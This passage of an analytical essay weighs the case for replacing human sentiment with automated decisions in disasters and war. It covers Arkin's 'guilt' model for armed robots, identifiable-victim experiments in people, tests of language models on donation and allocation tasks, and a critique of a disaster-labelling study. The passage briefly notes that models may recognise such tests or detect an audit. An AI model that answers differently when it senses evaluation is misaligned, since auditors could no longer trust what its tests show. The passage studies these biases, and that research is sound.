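The 2 is the number of civilians killed. The 50 is the penalty for exceeding the civilian deaths that the target's importance allowed, and the 25 is the equivalent penalty for the building. The 0.75 multiplier reflects the mission's importance. A more important mission would have a smaller multiplier, so the same deaths would produce less guilt. At a guilt level of 100, the aircraft would have lost all its weapons. Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing and that the numbers are arbitrary placeholders. For a real weapon, someone would have to decide what the values should be.

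Guilt makes people who have done harm more careful, and these engineers thought this effect worth imitating. A more defensible version of the third premise would therefore be that emotion serves useful functions but a machine can perform them by other means, though whether it can depends on the function.

### Emotion as information

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that people need emotion to choose well. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* summarises his somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that bodily signals draw attention to a decision and mark the options as good or bad, and that people choose more randomly and do worse without them. The original evidence came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*,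 such patients keep average intelligence and memory but make decisions against their own long-term interest.

Damasio's group tested the patients with a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay 100 dollars a card but carry losses that leave the player 250 dollars down after every ten cards. The other two pay only 50 dollars a card but leave the player 250 dollars up after every ten. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks, while the patients go on preferring the bad ones. Skin sweats slightly under emotion, and *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that the patients' skin responded to wins and losses but did not give the advance warning that would have helped them tell bad decks from good.

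Researchers still argue over what the Iowa Gambling Task measures. Some explain the results by what players consciously learn, and *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (2007) questions the design. In one of the good decks, every loss is exactly 50 dollars, and the 50-dollar win on the same card cancels it out. A player could prefer that deck because no card in it produces a net loss, without any sense of which decks pay off in the long run.

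Even if Damasio is right about people, a short program with no body could play the game well. It could draw ten cards from each deck, breaking even after forty draws, then take the remaining sixty from the two good decks at an average gain of 25 dollars each, finishing 1,500 dollars ahead. The patients had lost emotional signals that their brains relied on, so their poor play is no reason to expect the same fault in a system that never relied on such signals.

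The program does well at the card game, though, because the game has a score and the program was written to maximise it. IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* quotes the writer P. W. Singer's remark that firing at a tank is "just the same to a robot" as firing at an eighty-year-old grandmother. The difference can affect the robot's choice only if it is in the program. Engineers can include such differences for a familiar emergency because they know what is at stake, but in a crisis something may matter that nobody wrote down. For example, an official who hears that families from a flooded campsite have gone to the primary school may feel alarm before she works out that the evacuation plan counts the school as empty at night. Damasio's hypothesis is most relevant to that kind of surprise, which the card game does not contain.

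### Hesitation and mercy

Wilson (2025), a lecturer in law, objects that emotion also prevents harm. In *AI, war and (in)humanity*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, she accepts that emotions can lead to revenge killings. But she also regards them as a check on violence, because they prompt caution and empathy when it is hard to tell who is a civilian or how much harm is proportionate. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, she wants combatants to feel deep inhibitions about attacking civilians, and she doubts that an algorithm could reproduce those inhibitions.

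Testimony from one Israeli intelligence officer supports both sides. The Guardian's *The Machine Did It Coldly* (2024) quoted the officer, who had used Lavender, a system that helped to identify suspected militants in Gaza. The officer said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October and that a statistical mechanism deserved more trust than a grieving soldier, and added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Preferring the machine to a grieving soldier is Arkin's argument, made here by someone who had felt the grief. But the machine also made killing easier for the people who remained involved, which is what Wilson fears. Citing this testimony, the Prindle Institute (2024) argues that distance from the results of one's actions dulls the conscience. The Israeli military disputes the description of Lavender and calls it simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence,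 according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024).

Arkin and colleagues admit that their robot has no compassion, but answer that the laws of war already contain a good deal of it, so a robot that strictly obeyed them would in effect show compassion to civilians and the wounded. In one of their simulations, an aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the software blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property. This is the right result, but it depends on where the funeral was held. If the soldiers had buried their friend in an open field, that rule would not have applied. A human pilot might still have held fire, since mercy often means not doing something that the law allows.

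Arkin's sources suggest that such restraint may be common. He cites US Army interviews from the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since disputed those figures. If they are even roughly right, human feeling prevented much lawful killing as well as causing some unlawful killing. Robots could end both the restraint and the unlawful killing, but a survey of misconduct would record only the fall in unlawful killing.

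It is easier to design a robot to hesitate than to show mercy. Arkin and colleagues suggest that when the identification of a target is too uncertain, a robot could manoeuvre for a better view instead of firing, and could take longer over this than a soldier would because it can risk being destroyed. This deals with doubts about the target, but not with doubts about the system itself, like those of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile alarm to be false in 1983.

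### A decision by someone who understands it

Some critics would object to a machine's decision even if it saved lives. Wilson holds that respect for humanity requires, at a minimum, that somebody can take responsibility for a decision to kill and can know and state the reasons for it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots makes a similar objection in an Inter Press Service interview, *Enabling Machines to Make Life and Death Decisions Is Morally Unjustifiable* (2025). Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, insists that responsibility in war remains with humans.

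One answer is that the people a better system would save also have a claim. A family stranded on a roof would presumably rather be helped by a machine that sends the boat to them than by an official who fully understands their situation but sends it to the wrong street. Another answer is that having a human decide does not guarantee that anyone understands what the decision means, and human decisions often fail this standard already. Arkin describes drone operators in Nevada dropping bombs in Afghanistan and Iraq, and soldiers who, at long enough range, can pretend that they are not killing people.

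These answers work better for rescue than for decisions to attack people or leave them to die. Hardly anyone wants to be understood by whatever closes a barrier or sounds a siren. But when a medic tags a casualty black, leaving them to die, the family may want to hear why from a person who knew what was being decided, and a better survival rate elsewhere does not give them that. This objection is to how the decision was made, so it could be sound even if outcomes improved.

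### Moods and concern

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "sentiment" for feelings that affect decisions very differently. A mood is temporary and can change a decision even when nothing about the case has changed. Concern for people is a lasting disposition to care what happens to them. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the same official reading the same flood forecast on another day. Her dread after a humiliating false alarm will have faded, but she will still care whether the residents drown.

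The argument for removing sentiment is strong for moods, which add noise to decisions and which nobody would defend as reasons. No officer would write in the log that he approved a strike because his friend had died. The argument is also strong for empathy as Bloom describes it. People changed their view of the waiting list because an experimenter asked them to imagine the girl's pain, not because they had learned anything about her or the other children. Automation is one remedy, but a commander can also take a bereaved soldier off targeting duty.

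The argument for removing sentiment is weak when the sentiment is concern. Concern does not come and go, so removing it would do little for consistency. It also does not have to favour the person in view. Bloom says that compassion, unlike empathy, needs no particular individual, and that people can feel it for everyone caught in a disaster or for those not yet born. Concern is also why anyone includes lives when calculating a threshold.

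A defender of automation can reply that the system needs no concern of its own, because its designers acted on theirs when they set the threshold. This argument holds only when events resemble what the designers imagined. When events differ, a dispatcher who cares about the passengers on an evacuation bus has a reason to look for another road.

Lasting feelings are not always good. Contempt for an ethnic group can last a lifetime, and a commander's steady loyalty to his own troops can endanger civilians. Concern deserves protection only if it extends to everyone the decision affects. The case for an impartial rule is as strong when an official has a settled prejudice as when he is in a rage.

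### The rule of rescue

In *Bentham in a box*, the bioethicist Albert Jonsen (1986) described a feeling that is harder to classify, which he called the rule of rescue. People faced with someone about to die feel that they must save that person, whatever the consequences for others. They throw ropes to the drowning and send search parties into the snow. Jonsen had served in a group that assessed a life-saving medical technology. The evidence suggested that the technology was not worth its cost, but the group could not bring itself to say so, and the technology prevailed. Jonsen thought the urge to rescue had great moral significance but could also grow into a compulsion.

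Suppose a rescue crew in a flood has one helicopter and enough fuel for one trip. A man is waving from a roof, and the crew has a 90 per cent chance of saving him. Across the valley, twenty residents of a care home are out of sight, and each has a 10 per cent chance of drowning unless the crew fetches them. Going to the roof would save 0.9 lives on average, and going to the care home would save 2. A computer that counted expected lives would send the helicopter to the care home, but a crew that could see the man might well go to the roof.

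In this example, removing the crew's urge to rescue the man it can see saves about one more life on average. Concern for people is no reason to keep the urge, because anyone who cares about everyone in the valley also cares about the twenty residents. If the crew would change its mind as soon as the man was out of sight, it is choosing him because he is visible, which has nothing to do with how much his life matters. Flynn (2019), in *The Ethics of the Rule of Rescue*, likewise concludes that the impulse does not track what matters morally, and attributes it mainly to mental shortcuts and statistical mistakes.

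But Flynn also finds that following the rule helps build social trust and motivates altruism. People may be more willing to volunteer for a lifeboat crew, or to pay for one, if they believe that nobody in sight will be left to drown. In the example, the loss of trust from leaving the man on the roof would have to cause more than 1.1 deaths in the long run to make rescuing him the better choice. That seems a lot for one rescue, though perhaps not for a published policy of abandoning people. The crew might also reasonably trust what it can see more than an estimate of 10 per cent. Neither consideration depends on anyone's feelings that night, so a county could write both into a rule and let software apply it.

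It is also unclear how much the rule of rescue depends on emotion. McKie and Richardson (2003), in *The rule of rescue*, ask whether duty or sympathy lies behind it. Kohn, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2011), in *An analysis of physicians' and nurses' preferences for allocating ICU beds*, report on a questionnaire completed by 684 physicians and 438 nurses in American intensive care. It asked who should get the last bed: a gravely ill patient with little chance of survival, or a dead or dying patient whose organs could help others if staff kept them in good condition. Physicians were more likely than nurses to choose the gravely ill patient. They chose without a patient in front of them, which suggests that some of them hold the rule as a settled professional commitment. If so, being calmer would not change their choice, and anyone who thinks it wrong has to argue about values.

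### What would count against the premises

The first premise is empirical. It would be doubtful if officials made the same choices about the same cases whether they were frightened or calm, or if the effect of emotion was tiny compared with the ordinary differences between officials. It would also fail if emotion changed their choices in ways related to what matters, for instance if frightened officials ordered evacuations earlier and were more often right to do so.

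The second premise is also empirical, and researchers have to test it separately for each system. Evidence against it would be a system whose answers changed when only the emotional tone of a report changed, or thresholds that shifted with a council's latest bad experience.

The third premise is partly empirical. Researchers could collect cases in which people held back from something the rules allowed, or broke a rule out of pity, and see what followed. If such acts prevented more harm than they caused, and no written rule would have had the same effect, the premise would be false. The evidence is hard to collect because a shot that a soldier did not fire leaves little trace, just as nobody can identify the children whom Bloom's vaccine saved. The claim that people are owed a decision by somebody who understands it is a value judgement, so counting the lives saved could not refute it.

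The claim that removing sentiment improves decisions needs to be tested directly, by having people and automated systems decide the same cases and comparing the results. A system without sentiment could still do worse than people because its forecasts were less accurate.

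## Experiments on sentiment in people and in language models

To test whether sympathy distorts choices about whom to help, psychologists have mostly given people a few dollars and asked them to give some away. More recently, researchers have put the same requests to language models. The results of both bear on the first two premises of the argument for removing sentiment: that emotion shifts people's choices for irrelevant reasons, and that automated systems are free of such shifts.

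### The five-dollar experiments

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known test of the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one described person than to a statistical group in equal need. The researchers approached 121 people sitting alone in a student centre at a Pennsylvania university and paid them five one-dollar bills for an unrelated survey. Each person then read a letter about the charity Save the Children and could privately donate any of the money in an envelope. Some letters carried a photograph and a short description of a hungry little girl. Others gave figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Among people who read only the letter, those who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the figures gave $1.17.

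Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson made their giving more consistent by reducing gifts to the girl to only $1.36, while gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed, at $1.26. In another experiment, adding the statistics to the girl's description cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. In a third, people who had just done arithmetic gave the girl less than people who had just described their feelings about things like the word "baby". Neither exercise much affected gifts to the statistical victims.

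Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct sum to give, so the results cannot show that people give too much to the girl or too little to everyone else. They also suggest that appeals about one child may raise more aid in total, even if some of it goes to the wrong place. A donor who feels less sympathy can keep the money, but an emergency manager who decides against sending the only helicopter to the man on the roof will send it somewhere else.

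The evidence that feelings caused the difference is weaker than one might infer from the amounts donated. Participants rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and the ratings did not differ significantly between those who read about the girl and those who read the figures. Small and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people gave more towards a house for a needy family when the letter said the family "has been selected" than when it said "will be selected". Neither letter identified the family, so a vivid description cannot explain that result.

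### The failed replication

Maier, Wong and Feldman later found no effect in a preregistered replication of the first experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that identifiability explained an estimated 0 per cent of the variation in gifts, with a 95 per cent interval extending to 0.3 per cent.

The donations in the replication were hypothetical, as Raiyan notes in *Narrative over Numbers* (2026), whereas Small and colleagues used real dollars. People may be generous to everybody with imaginary money, which would leave less room for a difference. But Raiyan also cites a 2016 review by Lee and Feeley, which combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found only a modest effect. For a single described victim, the effect averaged 0.10 on Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the answers.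 The gifts in the original experiment had a spread of about two dollars, so a d of 0.10 would mean a difference of about 20 cents, compared with the original $1.66.

Even 20 cents may be an overestimate, because Maier's team reanalysed the earlier studies and found signs that positive results had been more likely to be published. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that the team's statistical method can pull estimates of real effects towards zero, so the reanalysis does not prove that the effect is absent. There is probably a small average effect, perhaps larger with real money, which gives the first premise only weak support. Bloom's waiting-list experiment is not open to quite the same doubt, because asking people to imagine a girl's feelings is a stronger prompt than showing them a photograph.

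### Numbers of victims

In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic (2007) asked why decent people had repeatedly ignored genocide. He argued that people who make great efforts to rescue one victim often become "numbly indifferent" to someone who is "one of many". Raiyan describes a 2014 experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues in which people's positive feelings, and the activity of a facial muscle that reflects them, declined as the number of children in need rose from one to two to eight.

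People also seem to care about the proportion of a group that is saved. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, summarises a 1997 study in which people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. If a water-purification unit could save 4,500 people in either a camp of 11,000 or a city of 250,000, the official deciding where to send it should, other things being equal, have no preference. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* objects that knowing about people who are beyond help should not discourage anyone from helping the rest.

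Sentiment may not be the cause of this. Small and colleagues suggest instead that a percentage is easy to judge because it runs from 0 to 100, whereas 4,500 lives is hard to place on any scale. If so, even a calm official would make the same mistake, and either a computer that counted lives or an official who did the sum on paper would avoid it.

Emotion is more likely to distort the choice between disasters. According to Small (2010), chronic destitution appears to move people less than sudden devastation, which would put a slow famine at a disadvantage against a flood.

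### Sixteen models and the same appeal

Raiyan gave versions of these experiments to 16 language models from nine companies in March and April 2026, and collected 51,955 usable answers. In the basic experiment, Raiyan told each model that it had just earned five dollars and could donate any of it to Save the Children, then gave it either a description of a child, such as Rokia, a seven-year-old from Mali, or the figures on food shortages. On average, the models gave $4.06 to the described child and $3.79 to the statistical victims. The effect size (d) was 0.22, about twice the human average in Lee and Feeley's review.

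The comparison with people is unreliable, however. A language model picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. With almost no randomness, the effect size (d) was 0.24. At a higher temperature, which produced about three quarters of the answers, it was 0.10, the same as the human figure. The average gifts to the described child in this breakdown, $3.62 and $3.52, are also inconsistent with the headline average of $4.06, since both are well below it. It is safer to conclude that the models slightly favoured the described child than that they were twice as biased as people.

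Individual models also varied widely around the average. Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and the instruction-trained Llama 3 70B favoured the described child, with effects between 1.4 and 1.6. GPT-5.2 (−0.85) and DeepSeek-R1 (−0.43), a model built for step-by-step reasoning, favoured the statistical victims instead. Two models gave the full five dollars every time. Changing the temperature reversed some results. GPT-5.2 favoured the described child at the low setting and the statistical victims at the higher one, while GPT-OSS-120B did the opposite. An agency that tested its model at one temperature and used it at another could therefore end up with the opposite of the bias it had checked for.

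The choice of story also made a large difference. The effect rose to around 1 in an experiment that used longer portraits of sick children, including a girl from Appalachia with freckles and a dog called Biscuit. These personal stories also brought out a preference for the nearer victim. The models gave $4.08 to the described American child and $3.80 to the one from Mali, but they gave almost the same amount to statistical groups from the two places, $2.88 and $2.80.

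In the experiment most like an emergency, the models had five dollars to split between Rokia and a general fund for the millions affected by the same food crisis, and could keep any amount. On average they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28.

The models also did not give more when more children needed help. They gave $3.29 when one child faced starvation and $2.38 when three million did, although the number of victims explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in gifts. Eight fully described children received the same as one. A donor could defend equal gifts, since five dollars buys the same amount of food either way, but giving less because more children are starving is hard to defend.

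### Training and step-by-step reasoning

Companies first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers. Raiyan compared the large Llama 3 model before and after this second stage and found that d rose from 0.47 to 1.38. He concludes that learning from human ratings amplifies the effect, but this conclusion relies heavily on one pair of models. Comparing the smaller Llama pair reveals little because the earlier version produced few usable answers and the later one always gave the maximum. Raiyan also accepts that the two versions may differ in ways other than the ratings.

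Warning the models about the identifiable victim effect did not help, although they could define it about 94 per cent of the time. After reading the lesson from the original experiment, they gave the described child as much as before and cut their gifts to the statistical victims by 18 cents. People who read the lesson had cut their gifts to the girl, so the models' result is closer to the reverse of the human one, although Raiyan likens the two. When the models were told more bluntly that the preference was irrational and that they should be consistent, the effect was still 0.27, compared with 0.30 and 0.35 after two more neutral lessons.

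Raiyan then asked the models to reason before answering, and varied what they should reason about:

| Instruction | Described child | Statistical victims | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step about the situation and the best use of the money | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think step by step about how the victims feel | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think step by step about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

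General reasoning nearly tripled the effect, even though the instruction mentioned how many people the money could help. In the human experiments, a more analytical frame of mind had reduced the effect. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence a model writes makes the next one more sympathetic, but he has not yet checked the reasoning itself for this pattern. Part of the rise may come from one Llama model that gave the described child the maximum almost every time.

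Only the instruction about lives saved per dollar removed the gap, mainly by raising gifts to the statistical victims. None of the exercises in the original study had raised those gifts among people. The instruction sets what the model should prioritise, so it is a value judgement, like an evacuation threshold, though a council could at least read and dispute it.

### Stories of blame

A request for help can also indicate whose fault the trouble is. For *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and asked 14 language models to divide $10,000 among several applicants at a time. One set of appeals varied the reason a tenant could not pay the rent. The tenant had lost a job after months of weak sales, had quit in the hope of finding something better, or had been missing shifts because of drinking. In another version, the tenant who drank had started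 treatment and was more than 30 days sober.

On average, applicants whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than those whose need resulted from an ordinary choice of their own. Applicants in that second group received $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause such as alcoholism. Mentioning treatment or a similar effort to recover added $795. These gaps were consistent across the models, and the pattern was the same when Lukk asked for ratings or rankings instead of dollar amounts. Gaps by race and gender were much smaller and depended on the prompt. The average gap by race, for example, was $36 when the appeals differed only in the applicant's name and $121 when the stories differed as well.

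The models may have been reproducing a value judgement more than a sentiment. Surveys in Western countries have long found that people think those responsible for their own hardship deserve less help, a view someone can hold calmly. Lukk did not ask people to divide the same money, so nobody knows whether the models were harsher than people would have been.

Either way, the pattern would be inappropriate in a rescue. Responders using START, the mass-casualty protocol, check whether a casualty can walk and breathe, and ignore how the injury came about. If a language model ranked requests for a rescue boat, its input might show that one family had ignored the evacuation order and that another had never received it. If it treated them as Lukk's models treated the tenants, it would rank the second family first, even if the water was equally high in both houses.

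### Anger at unfairness

Feelings other than sympathy also have effects in language models. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 1,159 adults in a game about punishment. The player watches one person divide 30 points with another, and can then spend up to nine of their own ten points to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishing took more points. The models punished more often than people did, tended to start as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, and were less influenced by how many points it took.

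Both people and models punished more when they were asked to report their emotions during the game. The increase was larger in three of the four models than in people. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models use something like emotion to decide. The experiment does show that asking about emotion changes the choice, but this has a simpler explanation. Once a model has reported anger, the report is part of the text it is continuing, and in human writing angry people tend to punish.

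Newer models have since replaced all four, and punishing a stranger over points is very different from rationing boats. But the result matters for anyone designing incident templates, because asking a language model to say how distressing each call is before it ranks the calls might change the order.

### How a system without feelings copies them

A language model learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text that people wrote. Articles about one starving child tend to continue with warm words and appeals for money, while tables of rainfall deficits tend to continue with more figures. A model has to learn this difference to predict well. When a prompt asks how many dollars to give, the model uses the same learned patterns to answer, which doesn't require it to feel anything.

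Human ratings can strengthen the pattern. If raters prefer the warmer of two answers to a story about a sick child, training makes warm answers more likely. It may also make the model more generous, even if no rater thought about money. Raiyan explains the Llama result this way. He also cites research by the AI company Anthropic, which found patterns inside a language model that correspond to emotions such as fear and distress and influence what it does. Nobody has shown that those patterns produce the identifiable victim effect. Whether they amount to feelings is a separate question, and the answer would make no difference to a family that lost its place in the queue for a boat.

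Language models copy human biases unevenly, so designers cannot assume that a model has every human bias to the human degree. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) reports a small test of five models, which read about a student whose classmate either returned her iPad safely or broke it. Most of the models rated the student's character higher when the iPad was broken, and the difference was larger than it is in people. But an expert witness's prestigious university affected their judgements less than it affects people's.

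A fixed formula is different because the story is not one of its inputs. The cost-loss rule uses only three numbers: a probability, a cost and a loss. A report listing the addresses at risk and a grandmother's letter about the children asleep upstairs lead to the same decision if they produce the same three numbers.

Feelings can still affect a formula's ranking through the numbers entered into it. A dispatcher shaken by a caller's crying may enter the case as more urgent than it is. An agency could also reintroduce feelings without noticing, by having a language model read the emergency calls and score their urgency for the formula to rank. The formula itself would still be impartial, but an emotional appeal like the grandmother's letter would now affect the ranking.

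Ignoring the story can mean missing important facts, however. A caller may mention that her father's oxygen cylinder will run out at four o'clock. If the form has no field for oxygen, the formula will not change his place in the queue, while a language model might well move him up. One compromise is to use the language model to extract facts, such as the depth of the water and any medical equipment, and a published rule to rank the calls. A supervisor could then check each fact against the call, which is much easier than checking a score for urgency.

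### What vignettes leave out

The donors in Pennsylvania were in no danger and had no deadline, and a poor choice cost them at most five dollars. Sympathy for a distant child is also only one of the emotions people feel in a crisis. These experiments did not examine an official's fear of the river or dread of another false alarm, or whether training and experience would protect her from either. Experienced responders might be less susceptible than students, but exhaustion on the third night of a flood could easily cancel that advantage.

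The experiments measure consistency, which is only one meaning of objectivity. Comparing the donations that two versions of a letter attract can show that people or models treat similar needs differently, but not which donation would have saved more lives, because the experimenters did not trace the money to any hungry recipients.

A further problem with testing language models is that they may recognise the tests. Raiyan took Rokia's description from a famous experiment, and the models could nearly always define the effect it was designed to show, so some of their answers may simply repeat a published finding. In Lukk's experiment, almost all the models split the money exactly equally when the appeals differed only in names suggesting a different race or gender, and mostly stopped doing so when the stories differed too. Lukk thinks the models may have detected an audit, but allows that equal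 shares might just be the right answer to such an easy question. He also declines to predict how the models would behave in any particular real system.

Recorded emergency calls would make a better test, if researchers knew how much danger each caller had been in. Dispatchers and models could rank the same calls, some with the emotional wording removed but all the facts kept. Researchers could then see whether the wording changed the ranking, and whether those changes moved the people in most danger up or down.

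## Direct comparisons of human and machine decisions

In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as students' academic success or patients' violence. Most of the judges were clinical psychologists. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the judges had.

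*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, meaning any fixed procedure for turning data into a forecast, was about 10 per cent more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. It did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formulas won in 63 studies, tied in 65 and lost in eight. Even when a formula only ties with a clinician, it is cheaper and available at any hour.

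Grove and colleagues left out non-human outcomes such as the weather, so none of their 136 studies is about floods. They also compared only predictions, not choices about when to act on them.

### Noise

Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency, because people often judge the same case differently on two occasions. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with an experiment that Goldberg published in 1970. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out the formula that best reproduced their judgements from 11 test scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used only the clinician's own way of weighing the scores, mistakes included, but applied it identically every time.

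For example, suppose an official estimates the river's peak 20 centimetres too high on average, and her estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres. Her mean squared error, a common measure that gives large errors extra weight, is 20² + 30² = 1,300. A formula that reproduced her average judgement would still be 20 centimetres too high, but without the variation its mean squared error would be 400.

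The formula still makes some errors, though, and if ten towns all use it, they will make the same mistake on the same night, whereas if each relies on its own official, some will guess high and others low.

Goldberg's clinicians were reading test profiles, a task unlikely to provoke fear or pity. Noise in human judgement can therefore be large enough to matter even without those emotions.

### When to trust experience

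Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition misleads people, while Klein studied experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders. The commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they found a flaw. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could also tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how.

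The two psychologists expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had long practice in it with quick, unambiguous feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right. The psychologists mention an early twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease.

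House fires meet both conditions because they follow physical patterns and the commander soon sees whether the plan is working. Kahneman and Klein warn that the same commander may have had no chance to learn about a fire in a skyscraper whose structural heat shielding is damaged.

Officials get poor feedback on evacuation decisions. A county official may order only a few evacuations in a career, and she can draw the wrong lessons from them. If one turns out to be unnecessary, she may conclude that she should have waited, even if the order was right given what she knew at the time.

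A trained model needs a regular environment as much as a person does. Kahneman and Klein list what an algorithm requires: the right variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. They don't list prompt feedback. A model can learn from the records of forty years of floods in an afternoon, while an official gains that experience only as the floods happen. A model can also use cues too weak for people to notice, which is one reason formulas outperform people when outcomes are hard to predict. Formulas also do better when a task is so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention.

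A model trained on the typhoid doctor's ward records would have learned that his predictions were excellent, and more data would not have kept it from repeating his mistake.

In a crisis without precedent, officials lack relevant experience and models lack relevant training data. An experienced person may still notice that the situation is strange, which Kahneman and Klein consider a sign of real expertise. A model will usually produce the same kind of answer as before unless its designers have added a check for unfamiliar inputs.

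### The Cranfield disaster study

In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025), a team led from Cranfield University in Britain, compared an AI agent with 61 people who had experience of disasters, using material from disasters. They report that the agent was right 88 per cent of the time and the people 63.3 per cent. They describe the agent's accuracy as 38.93 per cent higher, which is the relative difference; the absolute difference is about 25 percentage points.

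The participants' "decisions" were labels, not operational choices such as whether to send a boat or which of two villages to help. Each scenario had five stages on a website. In the first three, participants judged whether social media posts with pictures were informative, what kind of humanitarian information they contained and how severe the damage was. In the last two, they marked whether a satellite image and a drone image showed damage.

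The people and the agent also worked from different inputs. Dcruz and colleagues had trained five classifiers, one for each stage, on thousands of labelled examples from the same collections. The agent received the classifiers' confidence in each possible label, not the posts or images themselves, and had learned how to use those numbers over 80 million practice steps. The people got the raw posts and images and a short tutorial, but no confidence scores.

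Training on those labels was a considerable advantage, because some of the labelling conventions were hard to guess. To simplify the task, the researchers had merged categories so that minor damage counted as "major damage" in satellite images but as "no damage" in drone images. A participant who called a lightly damaged house undamaged in a satellite image would therefore have been marked wrong.

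Simply taking each classifier's top label scored 82 per cent, so most of the lead over people came from the trained classifiers. The decision-making agent, which the study was meant to test, added only about six points.

Only 12 of the 61 participants were stakeholders, the study's term for people professionally involved in disaster management or relief. The others were 30 volunteers and 19 victims of disasters. Stakeholders were 65.2 per cent accurate and victims 65.8 per cent, which suggests that the task depended little on professional skill.

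The average also does not show which labels the classifiers got wrong. One classifier found 89 per cent of the posts about damaged infrastructure but only 51 per cent of those about affected people. The drone classifier found 47 per cent of the destroyed buildings, so a search team that relied on it would have missed the rest.

Dcruz and colleagues report that the agent got all five labels right, for a score of 5, in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, but they also report a mean score of 1.4. These results cannot both be true, because the other 73 scenarios would have had to average about −84 on a scale that supposedly stops at −5. The count of perfect scores is probably the mistake, since a mean of 1.4 is exactly what 88 per cent accuracy over five labels would give. At that accuracy, with independent errors, only about 53 per cent of scenarios would be perfect.

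The claim that the agent was 60.94 per cent more stable has a similar problem. It rests on standard deviations of 0.384 for the classifiers' top labels and 0.15 for the agent. When single answers are scored as right or wrong, the standard deviation is 0.384 if 82 per cent are right and 0.325 if 88 per cent are right. Averaging the five answers in each scenario first gives a value near 0.15, so the study probably compared single answers with averages. If both were measured the same way, the improvement would be about 15 per cent. Neither figure measures noise, which would require showing the same item twice.

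### The price of a wrong label

The study's scoring rule adds 1 point for a correct label and subtracts 5 for a wrong one. If p is the probability that a label is correct, giving it earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 5 = 6p − 5

Answering gains points on average only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than 5/6, or about 83 per cent. With a penalty of 1 the break-even point would be 50 per cent, and with a penalty of 9 it would be 90 per cent. Choosing a penalty of 5 is therefore a value judgement about how bad mistakes are, like choosing the ratio in the cost-loss rule.

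The rule allows giving up 1 point for a new item instead of answering. People did this about 10 per cent of the time. The trained agent never did, so its 88 per cent result did not depend on this option, which was meant to allow for doubt.

The scoring also deducts the same 5 points for every mistake, although in a real search, marking a ruined building as intact could leave people under the rubble, while marking an intact building as ruined would only send a crew on a wasted trip.

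Dcruz and colleagues have shown that trained classifiers can reproduce their labellers' categories better than people who have only just learned them. This could be very useful when tens of thousands of posts arrive in one night, but it has little bearing on who should decide where to send rescuers.

### Triage in emergency departments

Hospital triage is a better test, because hospitals record what happens to each patient afterwards. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which sorts patients from level I, the most urgent, to level V. Nurses follow a set procedure, but they have to decide for themselves whether a situation is high-risk.

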